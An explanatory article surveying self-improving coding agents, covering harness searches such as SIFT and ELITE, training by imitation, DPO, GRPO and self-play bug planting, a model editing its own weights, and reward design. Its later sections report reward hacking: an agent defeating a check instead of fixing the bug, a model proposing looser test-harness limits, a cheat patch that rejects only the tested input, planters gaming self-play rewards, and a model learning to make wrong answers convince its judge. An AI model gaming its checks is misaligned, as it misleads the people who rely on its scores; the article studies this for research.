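An agent with twice the strength of another should win two-thirds of their comparisons. Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6. SIFT still runs these tests, but the search can continue without waiting for the results.

SIFT started from Darwin's initial agent and used o3-mini for the tasks. It reached 35.1% on Polyglot for at most $150, compared with Darwin's 30.7%. Three further runs reached 32.0% to 35.6%. The two methods used different models to write the edits, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method. SIFT reached 29.8% in a run without the judge, which suggests that the judge accounted for much of the advantage.

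On Terminal-Bench, the judge identified a problem that the search scores did not reveal. The agent with the highest search score, 19 of 50 tasks solved, had added a program for checking its own work but left it off by default. When Fu and colleagues tested this agent three times on the full benchmark, it averaged 28.1%, about the same as the starting agent's 29.2%. The agent the judge rated best had solved only 18 of the 50 tasks during the search but averaged 36.7% on the full benchmark. These results come from a single search. The judge was also a stronger model than the one doing the tasks, so the agent was not improving entirely through its own judgment.

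*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) presents ELITE, short for Explore-then-Integrate, which uses no task results. In each generation, the model first reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier edits, then proposes seven improvements. For each one, it specifies a limitation in the current code, a way to address it, and conditions for considering the work complete. Seven copies of the agent each make one of these changes, and a script checks that every trial version compiles, loads its tools, and modifies only permitted files.

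Next, the agent reads summaries of the versions that passed, selects one to three that seem compatible, and studies their full patches. It looks for mechanisms that work well together and avoids those that are redundant, conflicting, unfinished or needlessly complex. It then adds the chosen mechanisms to the original parent in a single change. The combined agent replaces the parent only if it passes stricter checks, including short scripted runs of its main loop. None of the versions attempts a benchmark task during the search.

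### ELITE's results

Ren, Rong and colleagues compared ELITE with Darwin and Huxley using two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Plus. Darwin and Huxley used results from 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. The researchers tested the final agents on those 60 tasks, and on 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot that none of the searches had used.

| Model and agent | Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
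|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek, Darwin | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek, Huxley | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek, ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen, starting agent | 33.3% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen, Darwin | 50.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen, Huxley | 48.3% | 54.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen, ELITE | 45.6% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

ELITE nearly matched Darwin and Huxley on Pro, even though those two methods had used the Pro tasks to select their agents. Their Pro scores therefore probably overstate how well the agents would do on similar new tasks. ELITE had not used results from any of the 60 Pro tasks, so its gain of 25.6 points with DeepSeek is stronger evidence of a real improvement.

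The results on the other two benchmarks depend on the model. With DeepSeek, Darwin got slightly worse on both and Huxley gained about one point on each, while ELITE gained 9.3 points on Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot. With Qwen, the older methods partly transferred. Both gained 6 points on Verified, and Huxley also gained 8 on Polyglot. ELITE still led, but only by 2.7 points on Verified and 3.3 on Polyglot.

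The DeepSeek figures for all three methods are averages of three runs. The worst ELITE run beat the best Darwin and Huxley runs on both transfer benchmarks, so its advantage there does not depend on one lucky search. With Qwen, ELITE had three runs but Darwin and Huxley had only one each. Repeating the searches also doesn't make the test sets larger, and on a set of 50 tasks, ELITE's gains with DeepSeek amount to fewer than five extra solutions on Verified and fewer than three on Polyglot.

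One explanation for the older methods' poor transfer with DeepSeek is that they edited agents in response to failures on the Pro tasks and also chose which agents to build on by their success on those tasks, so either step could make the agents too specialized. One of ELITE's ablations supports this. Ren, Rong and colleagues kept the seven trial versions but, instead of combining them, tested each on 30 Pro tasks and chose the best. The final agent reached 91.7% on Pro, higher than any other version, but only 70.0% on Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. However, this was a single run, and selecting agents by their task results doesn't always prevent transfer. In the original Darwin experiments, the agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%.

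ELITE was also much cheaper:

| Model and method | Task attempts during search | Tokens | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Darwin | 810 | 2.9 billion | 43.2 | $45 |
| DeepSeek, Huxley | 800 | 2.1 billion | 15.7 | $30 |
| DeepSeek, ELITE | 0 | 80 million | 4.9 | $8 |
| Qwen, Darwin | 820 | 2.5 billion | 48.3 | $125 |
| Qwen, Huxley | 800 | 1.8 billion | 19.7 | $90 |
| Qwen, ELITE | 0 | 70 million | 7.4 | $20 |

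With DeepSeek, ELITE finished 8.8 times faster than Darwin and 3.2 times faster than Huxley, partly because ELITE could make seven edits at once while Darwin made one at a time. The methods also had different budgets. Darwin and Huxley stopped after about 800 task attempts and ELITE stopped after ten generations, so it remains unclear what the older methods could have found for $8, or what ELITE could have done with $45.

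### What the validity checks do

ELITE does not score its agents on tasks, but it still depends on running them to check that they are valid. When Ren, Rong and colleagues removed these checks, the final agents averaged 59.4% on Pro, 51.3% on Verified and 45.3% on Polyglot over three runs, all below the starting agent's scores. A single edit can break an agent. In one generation, six of the seven trial versions scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on the Pro tasks, and the seventh scored 3.3%. Without checks, a broken agent can become the parent of the next generation and then has to repair itself.

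The checks are crude. In one DeepSeek run, they rejected seven of 48 trial versions, six of them because of false alarms from a type check. They also rejected two of seven combined agents, one for making tool calls in the wrong order and one for exceeding a limit on calls. An agent can also pass the checks without improving. Two of the five updates accepted in the same run lowered the score on Pro. ELITE could not detect this because the researchers measured the scores only after the search finished.

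Combining the trial versions seems to help too, though the evidence is thinner. When a model chose one of the seven instead, the final agent scored 83.3% on Pro, 68.0% on Verified and 64.0% on Polyglot. When the agent implemented all seven proposals together, without first trying them separately, it scored 78.3%, 72.0% and 66.0%. Each of these variants ran only once. In the generation with the 3.3% version, the method combined the trial versions without using any scores, and the resulting agent scored 81.7%, better than five of the seven but slightly worse than the best.

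### What the accepted edits are

Many of the changes are ordinary software engineering. For example, one DeepSeek run of ELITE improved the tool that runs shell commands. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit status, which is usually zero if the program succeeded. The old tool did not report this number, so a command that failed without printing anything could look like a success. The old tool also timed out on very long output.

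One trial version reported a command's exit status, and another fixed the reading of long output. The researchers tested them with a command that prints 100,000 lines and then fails with exit status 7. The first timed out, and the second returned all the lines but no exit status. A version combining the two changes returned both the lines and the exit status. A coding agent runs commands constantly, so fixing the tool that runs them can help with almost any task.

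Other edits in the ELITE runs fixed similar problems:

- The agent sometimes failed to recognize its own tool calls if a command contained a curly bracket inside single quotes. A new parser handled these correctly.
- A final review step had the agent look over its patch before submitting it. On one task, the agent removed three database files that it had left behind, containing 15,710 lines of text, and kept its changes to the source code.
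- One trial version made the editor accept approximate matches, so a request to replace `timeout_s` could change `timeout_ms` instead. The combined version allowed only differences in spaces at the ends of lines.
- A Qwen agent learned to find the tests most relevant to its changes. On one task, it selected two of 176 test files.

Darwin's agents also became able to view part of a file and replace a specific piece of text. Another edit made the agent try again if its patch was empty or changed only test files. In iteration 9, SICA wrote a tool that finds where a Python program defines a function or variable, and its SWE-bench score rose from 27% to 47%.

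Some edits work partly by using more compute on each task. Darwin learned to make several attempts and have a model choose the best, so a fair comparison would also allow the starting agent several attempts. Other proposed edits would have made the test easier without improving the agent. In SIFT's Polyglot runs, the model that diagnosed failures sometimes suggested longer time limits or more retries in the test harness, which Fu and colleagues blocked.

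### What the fixed model limits

A better harness can reveal ability that the model already has. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into Darwin's starting harness, it solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks. The same model solved 59.5% in the harness that Darwin had developed using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Some improved harnesses help other models less. The harness from Darwin's Polyglot run more than doubled o3-mini's score, but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, a gain of about three exercises each. Many of Darwin's changes seem to have solved problems that o3-mini had but the Claude models did not.

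There may also be little to gain when the model already does well without a harness. Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On its own, o3-mini scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA, while SICA's starting agent, which used o3-mini as a component, averaged 76%. Repeated edits helped little. The main agent often just passed the question to o3-mini, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that added instructions about how to reason sometimes interfered with reasoning the model could already do.

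With a simple starting harness, much of the improvement can come early. In the ELITE run with five accepted updates, the first raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the other four together added five points. ELITE also improved a more established harness, though this was tested in a single run. Starting from mini-swe-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, it raised the Pro score from 71.7% to 73.3% with the first accepted update, to 80.0% by the third, and to 83.3% by the sixth. The Verified score rose by 8 points and the Polyglot score by 6.

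The model also limits which edits an agent can make, because the same model finds flaws in the code and writes the patches. Differences between models can be larger than the gains from editing the harness. On the 60 Pro tasks, Qwen's final ELITE agent solved 45.6%, while DeepSeek solved 60.0% before making any edits.

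## Training the agent's own model

Unlike notes and harness edits, training changes the model's weights (θ). An agent with a note about `$` and `\Z` has to retrieve that note at the right moment, while a model trained on enough repairs of this kind may write `\Z` the first time, in any project. The model may also start writing `\Z` where `$` was correct, an error that can't be fixed by deleting a note.

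### Learning from finished jobs

The simplest method is imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning. Developers let the agent attempt many tasks, keep the trajectories that passed the tests, and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to write what it wrote in those trajectories. The training program minimizes

L = − average of log p(token | everything before it)

A token is a word or a piece of one. The average loss covers only the tokens the agent wrote, since file contents and test output came from elsewhere. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.2, the loss on that token is 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.8 lowers the loss to 0.22.

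*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) trains the model Qwen3.5-9B on its own attempts at training tasks over ten rounds. In each round, the model makes up to three attempts at each task and stops at the first one that a verifier accepts. The researchers then train it once on the accepted trajectories and some good ones from earlier rounds.

A successful trajectory may include pointless searches, and a model trained to imitate it also learns those. Luo and colleagues, cited in *CoTrace* (2026), note that loops or leaked answers can make a passing trajectory a poor training target. The source of the trajectory also matters. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) cites a study in which copying a stronger model's full trajectories under an improved harness made a weaker model worse, while training on the weaker model's own corrected steps helped.

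Imitation also leaves failed attempts unused. Zhou and colleagues describe a system called SOAR that recovers some of them by changing the task each attempt is matched with. A program that produces the wrong output for one task is a correct solution to a task that asks for that output.

Another way to use failures is to pair them with successes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a prompt x, a better continuation y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, and minimizes

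L = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a fixed reference model (usually the same model before training), σ a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β a constant. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the good continuation and halving that of the bad one lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63. But the pair doesn't show which step made the difference. One attempt at the Django repair might fix both username patterns and another only one, but the two trajectories would also differ in many ways that didn't affect the result.

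### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model makes new attempts throughout training, and each batch of attempts changes the weights that produce the next. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, for example 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. (The choice of reward is a large subject of its own.) The algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

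Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an "advantage" of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a success gets more weight when it is rarer.

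The update makes the tokens in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. GRPO maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" keeps ρ within the given range. If ε is 0.2, there is nothing more to gain from a token in a passing attempt once it has become 20% more likely, or from a token in a failing attempt once it has become 20% less likely. This limits how far a single batch can move the model. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

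Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including those in pointless searches in an attempt that passed. Pointless searches also occur in failing attempts, so over many groups their positive and negative advantages should roughly cancel. A habit that makes passing more likely, such as running the tests before submitting, should be reinforced overall.

### Tasks that teach nothing

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The attempts still use computing time, but their rewards contribute nothing to the model's update.

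If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a pass and a failure is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 90% for p = 0.25 but only 8% for p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. The useful practice tasks are therefore the ones the model sometimes solves, and a fixed collection contains fewer of them as the model improves.

New tasks are hard to obtain because each needs a repository that still runs, a description of the problem, and tests that distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. According to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), SWE-Gym has 2,400 hand-curated tasks from 11 projects, and SWE-smith has 50,000 automatically generated tasks from 128 repositories. Neither collection adapts to the model that trains on it.

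Hints can help an agent learn more from hard tasks. In Agent-RLVR (2025), the agent first attempts a task alone. If it fails, it tries again with guidance, such as a plan or an explanation of what went wrong. The model then learns by imitating the successful trajectories and by DPO on preference pairs of successful and failed ones. Training on 817 tasks raised the score of Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct on SWE-bench Verified from 9.4% to 22.4%, without hints during the test. The experiment covered only one cycle of training, so it doesn't show how long such gains would continue.

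OPD-Evolver also uses hints, but it trains the model using two copies of itself. One copy receives information that became available only after the attempt, while the other receives only what was available to the agent when it acted. Training moves the second copy's predictions toward the first's.

### A model that plants its own bugs

Self-Play SWE-RL produces practice tasks as the model learns. Wei and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta and a set of containers, each holding a repository and the software it depends on. They supplied no bug reports and no instructions for running tests. The same model, under different prompts, plants bugs and repairs them:

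1. As the planter, it explores the repository, works out how to run the tests, and writes a script that runs them and another that lists which ones passed.
2. It breaks the code by deleting large parts of it or undoing past changes recorded in the version history. The program still has to run.
3. It deletes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug.
4. A checking program confirms that enough tests pass on the original code and fail on the broken code. It also restores each changed file separately. If this doesn't make at least one failing test pass, the file was irrelevant to the bug, and the program rejects the task.
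5. As the solver, the model gets the broken code without its version history, along with a patch that reverses the changes to the tests. This patch is its only description of the bug.
6. The checking program puts back the original test files and runs them on the repaired code. The solver's reward is +1 if they all pass and −1 otherwise.

In Django, the planter could undo the username fix and delete a test that tries "alice" followed by a line break. The solver would see the deleted test and have to find the faulty patterns. (The actual system can demand bigger bugs than this, because it sets a minimum number of changed files and failing tests.)

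If the solver fails, its faulty repair can become another task, in which the code contains both the planted bug and the solver's mistakes. Wei and colleagues did not create further tasks from failed attempts at these new ones, since those would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

The planter's reward depends on s, the fraction of solver attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
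- −0.8 if the solver always succeeds or always fails
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The planter earns 0.55 for a bug that the solver fixes in two of eight attempts, and −0.575 for one that it fixes in seven. The planter can't know in advance how many attempts will succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward over eight attempts is 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸, which is highest at about p = 0.26. Wei and colleagues give a value of around 0.2. The reward therefore favors difficult bugs that the solver still sometimes fixes.

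After 150 training steps, the model's score had risen by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks use problem descriptions in ordinary language, which the model had not practiced on during self-play. Another copy of the model, trained on the same containers but with human-curated problem descriptions and tests, scored lower throughout. This is good evidence that self-made tasks can replace bug reports, although people still wrote the repositories and most of the tests in them. A typical training run used 512 GPUs.

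Wei and colleagues also trained each role separately. A model trained only to plant bugs got worse at solving problems, and one trained only to repair bugs from earlier self-play runs improved less than a model that did both. Rewarding the planter for the difficulty of its bugs worked only slightly better than rewarding it just for passing the checks, perhaps because one noisy number carries little information about what makes a bug hard. The advantage of self-play seems to come mainly from the changing supply of bugs and from what the model learns by making them.

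### Practice without repositories, and tests written by the model

Absolute Zero, an earlier system from 2025, uses small Python programs instead of repositories. The model invents the programs and their inputs, and running them gives the correct outputs. The model then has to predict an output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. As in Self-Play SWE-RL, it gets a higher reward for posing problems that it solves only occasionally. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way gained an average of 5.0 points on coding benchmarks and 15.2 on mathematics.

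Wei and colleagues object that such a model can learn only what follows from the rules of Python and what it already knows. They argue that a person who practiced with only a Python interpreter could master the language but would never learn what real codebases contain. For example, you can't work out from the rules of Python that Django has two username validators.

CURE trains one model to write both programs and tests for them. Better tests help pick out correct programs, and having both correct and incorrect programs shows which tests are useful. Reported accuracy rose by about 5 points for single programs and by about 9 points when the model used its own tests to choose among several. CURE still needs reference tests to help establish which programs are correct.

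A test should reject wrong programs as well as accept correct ones. A test that checks only that Django accepts "alice" will accept correct programs, but it will also accept the faulty validator. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the fraction of known wrong programs that each test rejects. If that test accepted all of ten faulty validators, it would score zero.

### How self-made practice goes wrong

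When Wei and colleagues simply asked the model to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial changes, such as replacing `var = 0` with `var = 1`. Training on these bugs worked less well than training on bugs made by deleting code. A mix of deletions and reversals of past code changes worked best.

They also identify two ways a clever planter could stop the solver from learning. The planter could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time. Whatever the solver did, it would then succeed at about the rate that earns the planter a high reward. Banning random numbers wouldn't prevent this, because the test could compute a number from the text of the solver's code and pass or fail based on that number. The planter could also stick to one kind of problem, such as multiplying longer and longer numbers. There would always be a length at which the solver sometimes failed, so the planter could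 keep earning high rewards while the solver learned nothing else.

These arguments are theoretical, and they apply only if the planter pursues its reward much more cleverly than the one in the experiment needed to. Wei and colleagues recommend basing problems on large and varied collections of real code, and stopping before the planter strays far from its original instructions. A later method, Anchored Self-Play, mixes real bugs into training and rewards the model for making changes that resemble those bugs.

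Labels can also be wrong when the same model writes the program and the test, because it can make the same mistake in both. A model that hasn't learned how `$` treats a line break will write the faulty validator and is unlikely to write the test that exposes it. The program then passes, and training reinforces the mistake. ZeroCoder's basic version is the most exposed to this problem because it estimates the quality of programs and tests from how consistently they agree, without any reference solutions or tests.

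### Learning where no test can settle the answer

Many kinds of work can't be checked by running a test. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied open-ended research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, such as testing a stock-trading strategy and writing a report on it. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, did the tasks, judged the results, and designed workflows for dividing each task among several copies of itself.

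In the first cycle, the model looked for a better workflow for each of nine training tasks and found one for eight. It ran each of these workflows 18 times and ranked the resulting trajectories by comparing them in pairs. The researchers then trained the model on up to 15 of the top-ranked trajectories for each task, 119 in all. They first removed the workflow from the prompts so that the model would learn to divide up the work without instructions. The trained model then took over all three roles for a second cycle.

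Judges from outside the loop, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compared the trained model's work with the original model's on three new tasks. Excluding ties, they preferred the trained model's work 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The model's own rate of agreement with these judges also rose from 73% to 93%, even though the training data contained no examples of judging.

Three tasks are too few to say much about research in general, but scores also rose on some public benchmarks. The score on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from scientific papers, rose from about 29% to 32%. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, though this drop could easily be noise.

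### Training the weights and harness together

An agent is limited by both the reasoning its model is capable of and the tools its harness offers, so improving only one leaves the other limit in place. *HarnessX* (2026) describes these limits as two ceilings and argues that improving the model and harness in one loop can overcome both.

The two changes can also interfere with each other. To find out, Zhou and colleagues propose testing all four combinations of old and new weights (W) with the old and new harness (H):

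I = score(new W, new H) − score(new W, old H) − score(old W, new H) + score(old W, old H)

If I is positive, the two changes together improve the score by more than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose the original agent scores 40%, new weights alone raise this to 44%, and a new harness alone raises it to 45%. If the two changes didn't affect each other, using both would give 49%. If the score with both is actually 55%, I is 6 points.

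*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2026) reports a case where *I* was clearly negative. In this benchmark, a strong language model acts as a researcher and has 24 hours and four GPUs to improve a much smaller agent. This is not quite self-improvement, since the researcher works on a different model, but the same problem arises. In one run on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps by writing code, GPT-6 Astra trained the small model to solve five more of 51 tasks than the untrained model. It then revised the harness. Under the new harness, the same trained weights solved four fewer tasks than the untrained ones, so *I* was −4 − 5 = −9 tasks. Training again on trajectories from the new harness gave the model a four-task advantage over the untrained weights.

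The 35 systems for which researchers submitted trained weights show how closely weights can fit a particular harness. Xiao and colleagues tested those weights, and the developer's own instruction-tuned version of the same model, in two harnesses:

| Weights | Researcher's harness | Reference harness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned by the developer | 30.2% | 37.8% |
| Trained by the researcher | 19.8% | 2.6% |

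The reference harness was better for the general-purpose weights, but the specially trained weights were almost useless in it.

On long coding tasks, most of the improvement came from the harness. The average score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 0.4% to 12.8% with the new harnesses, and to 18.8% when training was added. On TB-Lite, a smaller relative of Terminal-Bench, the corresponding scores were 2.5%, 16.3% and 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful researcher, tried training in all six of its coding runs but submitted the untrained weights every time, because each trained version had done worse. But every researcher used only imitation-style training on saved data, not reinforcement learning, so these results don't contradict the gains from Self-Play SWE-RL.

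Some systems take this dependence into account. *VACE* (2026) alternates between reinforcement learning and harness revisions, and tests each revision with the current weights before accepting it. *Evo²* (2026) trains the model that proposes harness changes, using the results of earlier changes, and reports better results than previous methods on three coding benchmarks. According to *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, a separate model with fixed weights carries out the coding tasks in Evo², so the training improves only the model that proposes the changes.

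Training can also move knowledge from the harness into the weights, as when Lee and colleagues removed the workflows from their training prompts. Whether this happens seems to depend on the training method. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* cites an earlier study in which imitation transferred the benefit of an improved harness to the weights. Its own training used reinforcement learning with the harness's rules kept in the prompt, and the knowledge instead remained in the harness.

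### Learning from users

A coding product can also learn from what its users do. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) explains how the maker of the code editor Cursor trains Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject its suggestions.

The company gives an example of a reward designed to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and staying silent earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

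0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The model never has to state p. It learns when to stay silent because poor suggestions lower its reward.

This kind of training needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next step. In 2025 that took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Withholding weak suggestions would account for some of that increase, even if the remaining ones were no better. In 2026 the company described applying the approach to Composer, the model behind its coding agent, and releasing new versions as often as every five hours.

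User feedback reflects real work, and users keep supplying new tasks. But a programmer may accept an edit after a two-second glance, and the username validator with `$` would probably have passed that check. People at the company also chose the reward and ran the training, so the model was not managing its own improvement.

### A model that edits its own weights

In all the methods above, a training algorithm sets the new values of the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-27B chose the changes itself, in an experiment on mathematics problems. It had access to a copy of its weights, its graded answers to practice problems, and a Python session with training functions blocked. It could run the copy up to 20 times per session to test its edits or inspect the copy's internal activity.

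The model found that its main problem was failing to finish, because it often reached the right answer and then repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. In its most successful session, it increased one setting called the time-step bias by 0.5 in all 48 of its linear-attention layers. According to the model, this makes those layers forget earlier text faster, so its reasoning is less likely to get stuck. Unlike the result of ordinary training, this change is simple enough for anyone to read in one sentence. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, and the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%.

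This was the last of eight sessions in which the model could check its edit on reserved problems before deciding whether to submit it. It withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. Every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. The submitted edits scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, in that order. Fan and colleagues describe this as a model that keeps getting better, but three unrelated edits would come out in rising order one time in six by chance. The check was also a poor guide to which edit was best. The first and last submitted edits both gained 2.5 points on the reserved problems, but they gained 0.5 and 6.6 points on the new problems.

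Smaller models from the same family failed. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4-billion and 9-billion models added random noise to some of their weights. The 4-billion model withdrew its edits after its tests showed that they had ruined the model, but the 9-billion model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

In another experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model, which left the copy unable to solve any problems. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and limited the extreme values in it and in 19 healthy matrices. This restored the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Repairing only the faulty matrix would have restored it to 55.0%, so the unnecessary changes to the other 19 lowered its accuracy by 22 percentage points.

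## Designing the reward

Training algorithms and harness searches both need a reward, a score that determines which behavior to reinforce or which version of the agent to keep. Both change the agent in ways that raise this score, whether or not its work improves.

### What each signal can tell an agent

Zhou and colleagues recorded which signals their 108 methods use to build or select changes. Most methods use several.

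| Signal | Methods | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution results, such as tests and builds | 99 | Whether the code meets a specific check | Anything nobody checked |
| Trajectories | 87 | How the agent got its result | Which steps mattered |
| Compiler messages and error logs | 55 | Where a failure appeared | What caused it |
| Model judgments | 43 | Whether the work looks right to another model | Whether it works |
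| Repository history, including past patches | 37 | How developers solved similar problems | Other valid solutions |
| Speed, memory use, security and similar qualities | 21 | Differences between patches that all pass | Trade-offs with qualities nobody measured |
| Human judgments | 5 | Whether developers want the change | Problems a busy reviewer overlooks |

Tests give the clearest signal of whether a patch works, but a run can fail because the patch is wrong or because a missing package kept the tests from running. A reward that treats both failures alike will penalize good patches.

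Compiler messages and error logs are better for deciding what to fix than for scoring the result. They often name a file and a line, but an error in one function may come from an earlier change to another. Code can also be wrong without producing an error message, as Django's validators were.

Model judges can assess qualities that nobody has written a test for, and are useful when running the code would take a lot of time or compute. SWE-RM, for example, predicts how good an attempt is without running the code. Human reviewers know more about what a project needs, including which code its developers could maintain, but they have limited time and don't always agree. Some systems try to get more use out of each review. Behavioral Rules turns review comments that developers accept into standing instructions, then tracks whether the same errors recur.

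### Similarity to a known fix

SWE-RL (2025), a different system from Self-Play SWE-RL, bases its reward on developers' past fixes. The model reads an old bug report and the relevant code, then writes a patch. The reward is the patch's similarity to the one the developers used, with a penalty for output in the wrong format. Calculating it takes little compute because the patch doesn't have to be run. GRPO then uses the reward to update the model's weights. The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, but this final score doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

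The weakness of this reward is that it favors one particular solution. Suppose an agent makes three attempts at the Django username repair, and a test tries "alice" followed by a line break on both validators. The developers' fix adds two lines, one for each pattern. A simple measure of similarity is

2 × (added lines in common) / (added lines in both patches combined)

- The half fix corrects one pattern and forgets the other.
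- The full fix leaves both patterns alone and adds a separate check that rejects any name ending in a line break.
- The cheat corrects one pattern, then adds two lines that make the other validator reject exactly the name used in the test.

| Patch | Tests | Similarity | A reviewer's likely ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half fix | 0 | 0.67 | 2nd |
| Full fix | 1 | 0 | 1st |
| Cheat | 1 | 0.40 | 3rd |

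If these three attempts formed a GRPO group, the test reward would reinforce the full fix and the cheat equally, each with an advantage of +0.71. The similarity reward would make the half fix more likely (+1.14) and the full fix less likely (−1.30). Adding the two rewards is worse, because the cheat then gets the highest total, 1.40, compared with 1.00 for the full fix.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. An agent might delete a failing test, look up the expected answers, or interfere with the program that computes its score. The Darwin Gödel Machine once raised its score by defeating a check instead of fixing the problem the check was meant to detect.

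Researchers can look for reward hacking by comparing the score that guided the agent with a hidden one. If an agent passes the visible tests on 90% of tasks and the hidden tests on 70%, the gap is 20 percentage points. Some of this gap may be honest error, especially on long tasks. Suppose the visible tests cover three-quarters of a job's requirements, and the agent meets each of the others independently 95% of the time. If the job has four requirements, one is untested, and an attempt that passes the visible tests has a 95% chance of meeting it. If the job has 20, five are untested, and the chance of meeting them all is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A larger gap on longer tasks therefore doesn't prove that the agent cheats more on them, and someone has to read the patches to find out whether it does.

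A score can also be wrong without any attempt to cheat. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using 120 recent programming problems from the LiveCodeBench collection. (This is a different Zhou from the survey's lead author.) A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them by reading the code. Zhou then selected one program per problem that the model had accepted, if there was one, and ran it on hidden tests.

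| Programs to choose from | Judge accepts the selected program | It passes the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 27% |
| 16 | 88% | 29% |

Having more programs to choose from made it much easier to find one that the judge rated highly, but hardly any easier to find one that worked, and the gap between the two grew from 20 to 59 points. With a larger judge, Qwen3-8B, the gap was still 38 points for the same 16 programs. An agent that writes several patches and submits the one it rates highest could have the same problem.

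### Training against a mistaken judge

Zhou also studied using a judge's verdicts as the reward in training. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics questions four times each, then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. DPO trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A hidden check, not used in training, compared its answers with the correct ones.

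After two rounds of DPO training on a judge's verdicts, the judge accepted 93.8% of the model's answers to 1,319 new questions, up from 71.6%. The model's true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%, so it had learned to make wrong answers more convincing. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's acceptance rate barely changed. The increase in acceptance therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts and not from DPO itself.

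The experiment was set up to leave plenty of room for this failure. The model had to answer without reasoning at length first, which kept its accuracy low. A judge can only be too generous about wrong answers, so

acceptance rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

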